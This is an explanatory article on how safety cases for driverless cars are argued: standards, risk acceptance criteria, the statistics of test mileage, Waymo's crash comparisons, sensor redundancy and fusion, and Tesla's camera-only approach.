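# Redundant sensing, simulation and explainability as safety arguments for self-driving vehicles

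## What does a safety case for a driverless car have to show?

A driverless car drives itself with no human supervising it. Before it carries passengers, its developer has to give regulators and the company's own management good reasons to think it is safe enough. Developers usually present these reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Crash statistics would be the most direct evidence, but fatal crashes are so rare per kilometre that a test fleet can seldom drive far enough before launch to measure their rate. Developers therefore also rely on indirect evidence, of which three kinds recur: redundant sensors and driving channels, tests in simulation, and methods that explain what the driving software does.

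### The system and its operating conditions

The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive the vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval law for fully automated vehicles, lists what the driving task includes: steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task does not include choosing the destination.

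Driver assistance performs only part of this task, or needs a human to supervise it. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the familiar "levels" of automation, classifies Levels 1 and 2 as assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as ADS. The levels depend on the role a feature's design gives the human, regardless of how well the human performs it. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because it acts only for a moment and then leaves the driving to the human. The difference between assistance and ADS matters greatly for a safety case because the developer of an assistance feature can count on a driver to catch some of its mistakes, whereas at Level 4 nobody in the car has that duty.

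No current ADS works everywhere. Each has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for, such as the streets of one city, by day or night, but not in snow. Under the EU regulation, the ADS must recognise rain, fog, light levels, lane markings and the other limits of its ODD. When it reaches one, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that safety engineers in other fields could often rely on a human operator to observe such limits, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. A driverless car has to enforce its own limits, even in a downpour that wasn't forecast, so its safety case must also cover what happens outside the ODD.

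### One pedestrian, two designs

Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h when a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead and walks towards its lane at 5 km/h. In a modular design, separate pieces of software deal with her in turn, along a chain like the one that Vyas and Xu (2024), in *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles*, describe:

- **Sensing:** cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Sensor fusion combines the data into one estimate of the surroundings.
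- **Perception:** software picks out an object, labels it a pedestrian and tracks it: 40 metres ahead, 1.5 metres outside the lane, approaching it at 1.4 metres per second.
- **Prediction:** at that pace she will be in the lane in about 1.1 seconds.
- **Planning:** the software selects a path and a speed, in this case braking within the lane.
- **Actuation:** controllers turn the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

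For road users who enter the car's lane, the EU regulation assumes that the car needs 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 6 m/s². At a speed of *v* metres per second, the car must avoid the collision if the time to collision is above *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2 seconds. At 60 km/h this threshold is 1.64 seconds, in which the car would travel 27 metres. The car covers 18 metres while the woman walks to the edge of the lane. If it starts braking only then, it has 22 metres left and cannot stop in time. If the prediction triggers the brakes at once, a deceleration of about 4 m/s² is enough.

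Errors pass down the same chain. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that ran into the back half of an articulated bus it was following. The robotaxi had detected both halves, but its tracking software discarded the back half in favour of the front one, so the planner worked from the wrong position for the bus. The modular design at least let engineers locate the mistake.

An end-to-end design replaces most of the chain with a single neural network that turns sensor data into a path. In the simplest version, developers train it on recordings of human driving, adjusting its internal parameters until its paths come close to those the humans drove. Nobody writes a rule for pedestrians, and no part of the network has to output "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead". The network can pick up cues that a hand-designed interface would discard, such as the woman's glance over her shoulder. But if the car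 fails to brake, engineers have no intermediate result to show whether the network missed her or misjudged her speed. Many designs lie in between, with stages that are trained together but still give some readable outputs.

The driving policy is the function that turns what the vehicle perceives into a planned path or control command. In a modular car, engineers can test the policy separately from perception by giving it a perfect description of the scene. In a fully end-to-end car, perception and policy share one network, so a safety case has to cover them together.

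### Three sources of danger

If the car hits the woman, the cause may be a broken part, a weakness in a system that works as designed, or an error a neural network learned in training. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate document for each type of cause.

ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, deals with harm from malfunctions, including software faults. An example is the computer that commands the brakes failing just as a pedestrian steps into the road. Engineers grade each hazard by the severity of the possible harm, by exposure (how often the situation arises) and by controllability (whether someone can still avert the harm). Koopman and Widen note that controllability is hard to apply to a car with no driver. They also point out that the whole approach assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent.

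That assumption fails if every component works to specification but a low sun dazzles the camera and the detector misses a pedestrian. This is a functional insufficiency, a weakness that causes danger although nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers it as "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The specification may have overlooked a situation, or the technology may be unable to handle it, and a triggering condition such as the low sun exposes the weakness. Developers following the standard search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they judge the remaining risk reasonable. Koopman and Widen doubt that this search can always finish before release. If road hazards are heavy-tailed, with very many kinds that are each very rare, much of the risk may come from situations that no one has yet met.

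The third case concerns errors in what a network learned. In Koopman and Widen's example, a network trained on too few people in yellow clothing might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses AI systems in road vehicles. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes it as guiding developers in building a structured argument about such a system over its whole life cycle. This case overlaps with SOTIF, since a detector that misses people in yellow also has a functional insufficiency. Learned errors are worth treating separately because they come from data and training, so a review of the code or of the sensor's range would not find their cause. Such a network also often gives no warning that it has encountered something its training left out.

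### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case addresses these dangers with claims, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "Within its ODD, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the car avoids any unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h." (The EU regulation contains almost exactly this requirement.) Evidence is what the developer can show in support of a claim, such as track tests, simulation logs or failure records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and people skip it most easily. Suppose the car passes 10,000 simulated crossings, all in daylight. Those results support a claim about daylight, and to extend it to night, the developer needs either more tests or a reason to think that darkness makes no difference.

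A full safety case starts from a top claim, roughly "this ADS is acceptably safe in this ODD", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to settle. Loba and colleagues report that the car industry widely treats the argument as something to finish at the end of development, using whatever documents exist by then. Citing earlier work, they warn that engineers who write the argument after collecting the evidence tend to build it around the evidence they have and miss the gaps. They propose developing the argument and the car together from the first concept onwards.

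The wording of the top claim matters just as much. Koopman and Widen observe that under UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, the people who write the safety case also define what "safe" means in it. A reader should therefore check that definition before the rest of the case.

### How safe is acceptable?

Nobody can promise zero risk in open traffic, so every safety case needs an acceptance criterion, a rule for deciding when the remaining risk is low enough. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists several from other industries, including reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" and being "generally at least as good as" an existing system. Two criteria dominate for driverless cars.

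ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The definition sets no numerical threshold, and instead counts a risk as unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable in the context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, carmakers identify hazards, reduce the risk of each, and call the system safe when no single hazard still poses an unreasonable risk.

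The other is a positive risk balance, which means that the ADS causes less harm overall than human drivers would in the same conditions. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017, along with other requirements. It is difficult to apply because it needs a fair baseline for human drivers on the same roads, in the same weather and in the same types of vehicle, though it sounds more objective than the first criterion.

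A car can meet either criterion and fail the other. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. For example, if human drivers cause 100 deaths over some distance, 20 of them pedestrians, the ADS would cause 50, 40 of them pedestrians. The balance is clearly positive, but the system saves car occupants while killing twice as many pedestrians, and many would call that risk unreasonable. The reverse can happen when engineers assess hazards one at a time. If an ADS has 200 separate hazards, and each looks tolerable at one death per billion hours of driving, together they cause one death per five million hours. That is twice the indicative limit of one per ten million hours that the European Commission derived from accident data for human-driven vehicles.

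Both criteria, as developers usually measure them, can also miss harm that doesn't involve a crash. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, often by standing still in the way. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed that any of these cases caused an injury, but a fire engine that arrives late is still a safety problem.

Regulators have tended to merge the two criteria. The original 2022 text of the EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a comparable manually driven vehicle, which makes the first criterion a version of the second. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) calls this human baseline a minor weak spot because it leaves unclear how a manufacturer should handle anything beyond net accident statistics. The imaginary car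 that kills more pedestrians might still fail in Europe, though, because separate clauses set minimum performance for avoiding pedestrians and forbid ranking the lives of people outside the car below those inside. The global rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 require driverless vehicles to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation for vehicle approvals remains a draft until at least the end of January 2027, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

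*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at Waymo, the US robotaxi company, describes twelve criteria that the company reviews before it releases a new version of its ADS. They cover both totals, such as predicted collisions per million miles against a human benchmark, and behaviour in particular situations, such as obeying traffic rules. No criterion formally outranks the rest, and senior managers weigh them together because the company does not think anyone can yet combine all the risks in one figure. That seems the more honest position, but it relies heavily on judgement, and the paper omits the numerical targets that an outsider would need to check it.

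### What each kind of evidence is for

Redundancy supports the claim that the car tolerates single failures. If the front radar fails, the camera and lidar can still detect the woman. If the main computer fails, a second channel can still stop the car. A channel is a chain of sensors, computing and software that can perform a safety function by itself. Redundancy addresses broken parts most directly. It helps against functional insufficiencies only where the channels have different weaknesses, because low sun that dazzles one camera will also dazzle a second one mounted beside it.

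Simulation supports the claim that the car behaves acceptably across many situations, including rare ones and ones too dangerous to stage with a real pedestrian. Two of the criteria that Favarò and colleagues describe depend heavily on simulation. One compares the ADS with a reference driver model, a mathematical model of a human driver, in conflicts that other road users start. The other is the predicted collision rate, which combines observed collisions and near misses with simulated ones. This evidence is reliable only if the simulation is, so the EU regulation also requires manufacturers to show that their virtual tools are credible.

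Explanation supports the claim that the car's decisions rest on the right grounds. A driving policy that brakes for the painted stripes of a crossing rather than the person on them would pass every test in which pedestrians use a crossing, but would hit someone who steps off the kerb between junctions. Pass rates cannot reveal this flaw until someone thinks to test the second case. A method that shows what the policy responded to might reveal it without that test, provided that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the output. Explanation is the least established of the three arguments in practice; none of Waymo's twelve criteria requires an explanation of the driving policy's decisions.

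## Why can test driving alone not prove that a driverless car is safe?

The standard calculation of how far a test fleet would have to drive comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They took the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculated the distance needed to show that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher.

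### The arithmetic of rare deaths

The most favourable case is a fleet that never kills anyone. Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a fatal failure, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*pn*). A clean record is evidence against a failure rate of *p* only if a fleet with that rate would be unlikely to produce it. So we choose a small probability α, usually 5%, and require e^(−*pn*) to be no larger than α. Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure bound:

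*n* ≥ −ln(α) / *p*

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below a given limit, a fleet must drive about three times the average distance between failures at that limit without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it. The same requirement limits what a developer can show from test data about how often two sensors miss the same object.

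The formula can also be used in reverse to show how little a short test can prove. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require a developer to drive a light vehicle 50,000 test miles with a human driver aboard before getting a driverless permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At 95% confidence, 50,000 miles without a death rules out only death rates more than about 5,500 times the human rate. Such a test can screen out a car that is plainly not ready, but it provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

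A single death raises the number of test miles required. The probability of one death *or fewer* in *n* miles at the human rate *p*, which is e^(−*pn*)(1 + *pn*), must then fall to 5%. That takes about 435 million miles. With two deaths, the requirement rises to about 578 million.

A claim to be better than humans by a modest margin is harder still. Write λ₀ for the human death rate and λ₁ for the fleet's true, lower rate. Kalra and Paddock's formula is

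*n* = λ₁ × ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where *z*₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and *z*₂ depends on how sure the developer wants to be of passing the test if the fleet really is better. For a fleet that is 20% better, 5 billion miles give only an even chance of passing, and an 80% chance takes 11 billion, or about 500 years for the 100 cars. The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so a fleet only 5% better would need 215 billion miles. Less serious outcomes are much easier to measure. To show a 20% improvement in reported injuries, with the same confidence and chance of passing, takes 161 million miles.

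All of these figures are calculated as if the human death rate were fixed and exactly known, which it isn't. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. It can also rise. Later testimony from RAND put it at 1.12 for 2015.

### What the largest fleet has shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its public safety hub, Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with a human benchmark. The ratios and 95% intervals below are calculated from the hub's figures using a Poisson model, the usual method for counts of rare events, and treat the benchmark as exact.

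| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

The mileage is now ample for the first two outcomes and sufficient for serious injuries, though the hub's figures imply only about three serious-injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. The hub marks a case as "unknown" if Waymo can't get the police report in time. If three such cases turned out to involve serious injuries, the ratio of actual to predicted crashes would double to about 0.10.

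The benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts for the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. Both rates count crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes for the benchmark alone would make the robotaxis look almost twice as bad.

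Waymo also raises the benchmark for reported injuries to account for a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. This correction is uncertain, and Waymo concedes that the true share may differ between cities. Without any correction, the benchmark would drop to about 2.6, but Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The hub applies the same methods to later data. Its weakest result for injuries is in front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 88 of these, against a predicted 169.

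Waymo says that it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them as a separate category. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than that. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets. All operators together had reported two deaths to the federal regulator since 2021, according to the California State Assembly's paper of June 2026.

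The question may not stay open for as long as Kalra and Paddock feared, because their largest figures concern a fleet only slightly better than human drivers. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the human one, in line with its injury rate, it would have an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, few enough to show that it is safer than human drivers. The company had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It is now adding roughly 100 million every six months. But collecting those miles exposes passengers and the public to the very risk being measured, so they cannot have justified the decision to launch. Waymo describes the record as a check after the fact, and relies on its safety case for the claim that a release is safe enough.

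### Is the human benchmark fair?

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Companies must report even minor bumps to the federal regulator, but human drivers often don't report them to anyone. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh and colleagues (2026) therefore used the companies' crash reports to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. No other company published enough mileage for a comparison.

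Like Waymo's own analysis, this one found a lower crash rate than for human drivers, but the reduction was smaller and varied more between cities. According to Collision Repair Mag, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had two or three such crashes. The San Francisco figure is more informative, since Waymo's hub shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and count different crashes, but they show that the size of the benefit depends on which crashes are counted.

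Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that data on automated vehicles is much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. That is true, and the reasonable-person test leaves room for judgement. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a written version of the test and classed 26.8% of comparable crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, the reduction would shrink from 68% to about 61%. A weaker objection is that 50 million miles is tiny beside the 222 billion that humans drove. Waymo correctly replies that almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller sample, so a larger human sample makes hardly any difference.

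Empty cars are a more serious problem, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. In the crashes Jang compared for injuries, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. The share was 44% for occupied robotaxis, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that its figures include people outside the car and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes that set off an airbag are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence that the cars have fewer substantial crashes, but empty seats may still explain some of the reduction in injuries.

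Critics can also question whether the average driver is the right standard. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, so the average includes many people who should not have been driving. Waymo argues that this standard measures the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Modern safety features therefore explain little of the difference, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of drunk driving.

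A cautious robotaxi could also cause other drivers to crash, for instance by braking so abruptly that the car behind hits it. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven ones, which is evidence against this concern. The hub's comparison can't fully settle the question because it excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, such as when a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a lamp post. Waymo omits these crashes because police data would not list an untouched human-driven car either.

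### Limits that more miles do not remove

The zero-failure bound assumes that *p* stays constant, but developers keep changing the software, so the driving record combines results from different systems. For example, a fleet might drive 250 million miles on older releases with a death rate of 0.5 per 100 million miles, then 20 million miles on a new release with a rate of 5. The expected total is 2.25 deaths, or 0.83 per 100 million miles. This combined rate is lower than that of human drivers, even though the new release is more than four times as dangerous as they are.

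Counting only the new release's miles avoids mixing versions but discards most of the evidence. Twenty million miles without a death can rule out only death rates above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Waymo pools data from its releases for this reason, and notes that researchers pool several carmakers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's past record, but it can't establish that the next release is safe. Bayesian methods can carry over some evidence from older versions, but only by assuming how similar the versions are. The hardware changes too. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it had begun testing its sixth-generation system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board.

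The other limit is the operational design domain. A crash rate is an average over the conditions the cars met, weighted by how often they met them. None of the five areas in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, and the company leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Yet the company is preparing driverless service in Denver, where it snows, and plans to start in London and Munich. More miles in Phoenix would narrow the interval for Phoenix but would not show how safe the cars are on a snowy street in Denver. Waymo argues that its record builds confidence in its process for approving each release, and therefore in its expansion to new cities. The record supports that process only for the conditions in which Waymo has already tested its results.

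Even in a familiar city, some conditions are too rare for the average to reflect. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road. According to the California State Assembly's paper, Waymo has since updated them to handle blackouts better. The cars had driven millions of ordinary miles on the same streets with little sign of the problem, and because they share their software, many of them failed at once. This violates the bound's other assumption, that each mile is an independent trial, since a hundred cars running the same software in the same blackout provide little more evidence than one.

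## Which sensor failures can another sensor cover?

When test mileage is too low to demonstrate safety, developers can argue that redundant sensors make up for it because if one misses a pedestrian, another will detect her. Whether another sensor will detect her depends on what each sensor measures, what degrades it, and how the software combines the results.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the direction, brightness and colour of incoming light. It is the only one of the three main sensors that can reliably read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. But a single image contains no distances, so software has to estimate them from geometry. If it relied only on the assumption that people are 1.7 metres tall, it would place a 1.55-metre woman standing 40 metres away at 44 metres. Real systems also use other cues, such as where her feet meet the road, but the result is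 still an estimate.

The most common form of lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Light takes 267 nanoseconds to reach a pedestrian 40 metres away and return, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The lidar sends pulses in many directions to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. It works at night because it supplies its own light, but dark clothing that absorbs the laser can leave a gap in the cloud.

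Radar does something similar with radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 GHz. It also measures closing speed directly, because motion along the line of sight shifts the frequency of the echo by 2*vf*/*c*, where *v* is the closing speed, *f* the transmitted frequency and *c* the speed of light. At 77 GHz, each metre per second adds about 510 Hz. Motion across the line of sight adds almost nothing. The woman who steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead is walking nearly at right angles to the line of sight, so her walking changes the closing speed by only about 0.1 metres per second, which makes her hard to distinguish from a lamp post by closing speed alone.

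How weather affects a sensor depends largely on the wavelength it uses. A fog droplet is typically about a hundredth of a millimetre across, larger than the wavelength of light but hundreds of times smaller than that of radar. Fog therefore scatters light, degrading the camera and the lidar at the same time, but lets radar through.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how the three sensors degrade. Exteroceptive sensors measure the outside world. The table combines the paper's descriptions with the physics above.

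| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Poor away from headlights and street lights | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Glare | Image can saturate and lose objects | Strong sun can add noise | Unaffected |
| Fog | Loses contrast | Shorter range, fewer points | Little affected |
| Rain | Drops blur or block the view | Shorter range; a wet road returns fewer points | Little affected by falling rain; water on its cover weakens the signal |
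| Range | Distance estimated only | Distance measured accurately | Long reach, but a coarse outline |
| Speed | Inferred from successive images | Usually inferred from successive scans; some types measure it directly | Closing speed measured directly |
| Reading signs | Yes | Shape, but rarely the message | No |

### Complementary or redundant?

Two sensors are complementary if each does part of a job, and redundant if each can do the whole job. A radar might report an object 40 metres ahead while the camera identifies it as a person. The planner needs both pieces of information, and if the camera fails, it loses the information that the object is a person, who may keep walking. But if the job is only to brake for any solid object in the car's lane, the radar alone may be enough.

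A car can have redundancy for one function and lack it for another. On a clear night, a camera and a lidar may each be able to detect a pedestrian under a street light. But the same car depends on its cameras to read a traffic light, however many lidars and radars it has. To show redundancy, a safety case therefore needs to list each safety function, not just the types of sensor, and show that the car can still perform it after losing any one sensor, in each kind of weather within the operational design domain.

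### Three ways to combine the data

The point at which software merges the data affects which failures a second sensor can cover.

In early fusion, the software merges the data before it looks for objects. It uses the calibration, a record of where each sensor sits and which way it points, to work out which camera pixel each lidar point falls on. Then it attaches the measured distances to those pixels, and a single network searches the combined data for people and vehicles. A faint outline in the image and a handful of lidar points might together be enough to detect the woman, even if neither would be enough alone. But detection then depends entirely on one network and on accurate alignment. If the lidar shifts in its mount, the software attaches the distances to the wrong pixels, and there is no separate result to check them against.

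In intermediate fusion, each sensor has its own network that converts its data into features, which are sets of numbers describing patterns such as edges or upright shapes. The software places the features on a shared map of the area around the car, and another network merges them and identifies objects. During training, this network learns how much weight to give each sensor in different situations. For example, it can learn to rely on lidar in the dark, but only if its training included enough dark scenes. Developers can also blank out a sensor during training so that the network learns to work without it. But the learned weights are hard to inspect, which makes it hard to show that either sensor would be enough alone.

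In late fusion, each sensor has a complete detector that produces its own list of objects. The software pairs entries that seem to describe the same object and combines their measurements, often by weighting each one by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If the camera places the woman at 44 metres with an error of 4 metres, and the radar places her at 40 metres with an error of half a metre, the combined distance is

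(44/4² + 40/0.5²) / (1/4² + 1/0.5²) ≈ 40.1 metres

The camera gets less than 2% of the weight in the distance estimate but may get most of the weight in the direction estimate. Late fusion, which merges the detectors' lists of objects, suits a redundancy argument best because engineers can test each detector separately. But each detector discards uncertain objects before the lists are merged. If both detect a woman with 40% confidence and report only objects above 50%, neither list includes her.

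### Act if either detects it, or only if both do?

Late fusion also needs a rule for objects that appear on only one sensor's list. Suppose low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera, but the radar detects her. Later, the radar picks up a strong reflection from a metal plate in the road, while the camera correctly shows a clear lane. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it avoids the pedestrian but also brakes needlessly for the plate. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents the needless braking but causes the car to hit the pedestrian.

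Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between missed pedestrians and false obstacles. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, the camera misses 10 and the radar misses 30, including 5 that both miss. Over a given distance, the camera reports 4 false obstacles and the radar reports 20, including one that both report.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 10 | 4 |
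| Radar only | 30 | 20 |
| Brake if either detects | 5 | 23 |
| Brake if both detect | 35 | 1 |

If the car brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian, adding the radar halves the camera's misses but makes needless braking almost six times as common. If it brakes only when both sensors detect one, the car misses more pedestrians than it would with either sensor alone. The car misses the five people whom neither sensor detects under every rule, so the value of the second sensor depends heavily on how often the two fail together.

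Needless braking is also a safety problem, since a driver behind may not stop in time. Developers can limit both this risk and the risk of hitting a real obstacle by having the car slow gently when either the camera or the radar reports an obstacle, and brake hard when both do. They can also add a lidar and have the car act when two of the three sensors agree. The car would then brake for a pedestrian whom the camera missed in low sun if the radar and lidar both detected her, and would ignore a metal plate that only the radar reported as an obstacle. In fog, however, the camera and lidar might both miss the pedestrian, and the car would ignore the radar's correct report.

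### Faults that pass through fusion

In the examples so far, a sensor either detects an object or doesn't. Many faults instead produce data that looks normal but is wrong. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by cause into five classes: hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" (combined) faults. They also count triggering conditions, such as dense fog, as faults.

**Hardware.** A second sensor covers a sudden failure best, because the missing data is obvious. Slow decline is harder to notice. As a lidar's laser diode ages, its range shrinks and faint objects drop out of its point cloud. The camera may still detect those objects, so the car drives normally. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can mask such degradation without identifying the faulty sensor. The car then has less redundancy than stated in its safety case, and nobody finds out until the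 camera fails too. Redundant sensors therefore need separate diagnostic software that checks each one.

Another sensor can cover some failures caused by the environment. Radar can cover for a camera in glare, and lidar can cover for one in darkness. But mud, dirt or insects can obstruct all three types of sensor, and a dirty road can coat several of them in one trip. The environment can also cause false detections. Radio waves that bounce off a barrier before returning can make radar detect a "ghost" vehicle where the road is empty. Whether the car reacts then depends on whether its rule requires detection by either sensor or by both.

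**Calibration.** If vibration turns a camera by one degree, every object it detects at 40 metres appears 0.7 metres to the side of its true position. In the kerb example, the woman would appear 2.2 metres outside the lane instead of 1.5, and the software would predict that she will enter it in 1.6 seconds rather than 1.1. A correctly aligned lidar would still place her at 1.5 metres, but late fusion has to tolerate small differences between sensors, so it might average the two positions. With a larger error, it might fail to match them and report two people. Drift from ageing or vibration is especially hard to detect because the system keeps working while its sensors' measurements slowly diverge. A knock or a repair can cause the same error suddenly.

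**Software failures** are faults in the code inside a sensor, not in the networks that later interpret its data. If a sensor's driver software crashes and the data stops, a second sensor can take over as long as the car notices. Late data is more dangerous. Suppose a radar's list of objects arrives 0.3 seconds late but is timestamped as current. At 60 km/h the car moves 5 metres in that time, so every stationary object ahead is 5 metres closer than the list shows. Fusion combines these old positions with fresh ones from the camera, and the result can be worse than the camera's estimate alone.

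Sensor faults that do little harm alone can become harmful in combination with other faults or conditions. A small crack in a camera lens may matter little until moisture enters it, and a slightly unbalanced lidar scanner may work adequately until fog produces shifting blind spots. These symptoms can resemble normal variation in a scene, and a diagnostic check designed for one fault at a time can miss them. Possenti and colleagues derived the combinations by pairing single faults from their other classes, so they are plausible hazards rather than failures recorded on the road.

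The paper offers a taxonomy and a toolkit but no failure rates. The toolkit contains 94 routines that add artificial faults to recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, each with four levels of severity. A developer could use it to test whether a fusion system still works when a camera is misaligned. To claim that such failures are rare enough, the developer would also need records of how often cameras drift out of alignment in service and how soon the car detects it.

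### The case for cameras alone

Tesla, the US carmaker, treats conflicts between sensors as a reason to rely on cameras alone for driver assistance. It began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and calls the camera-only approach Tesla Vision. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in a public post in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety because the car has no clear way to decide which sensor to follow when they disagree with the cameras. FenderBender's *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Tesla 'Phantom Braking' Complaints* reports that he also claimed in December 2021 that radar "has trouble seeing small pedestrians" whom Tesla's cameras detect easily.

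The argument for using only cameras has some force. People drive mainly by sight, and road signs and signals are designed for human eyes. A network trained on enough video can learn to judge distance and speed from many visual cues, and removing a low-resolution radar also removes its false detections. The argument is stronger against older car radars than against lidar or newer radars with finer resolution. According to an Electrek report summarised in 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), Musk conceded in private that high-resolution radar with cameras would beat cameras alone, but said that no satisfactory radar was available.

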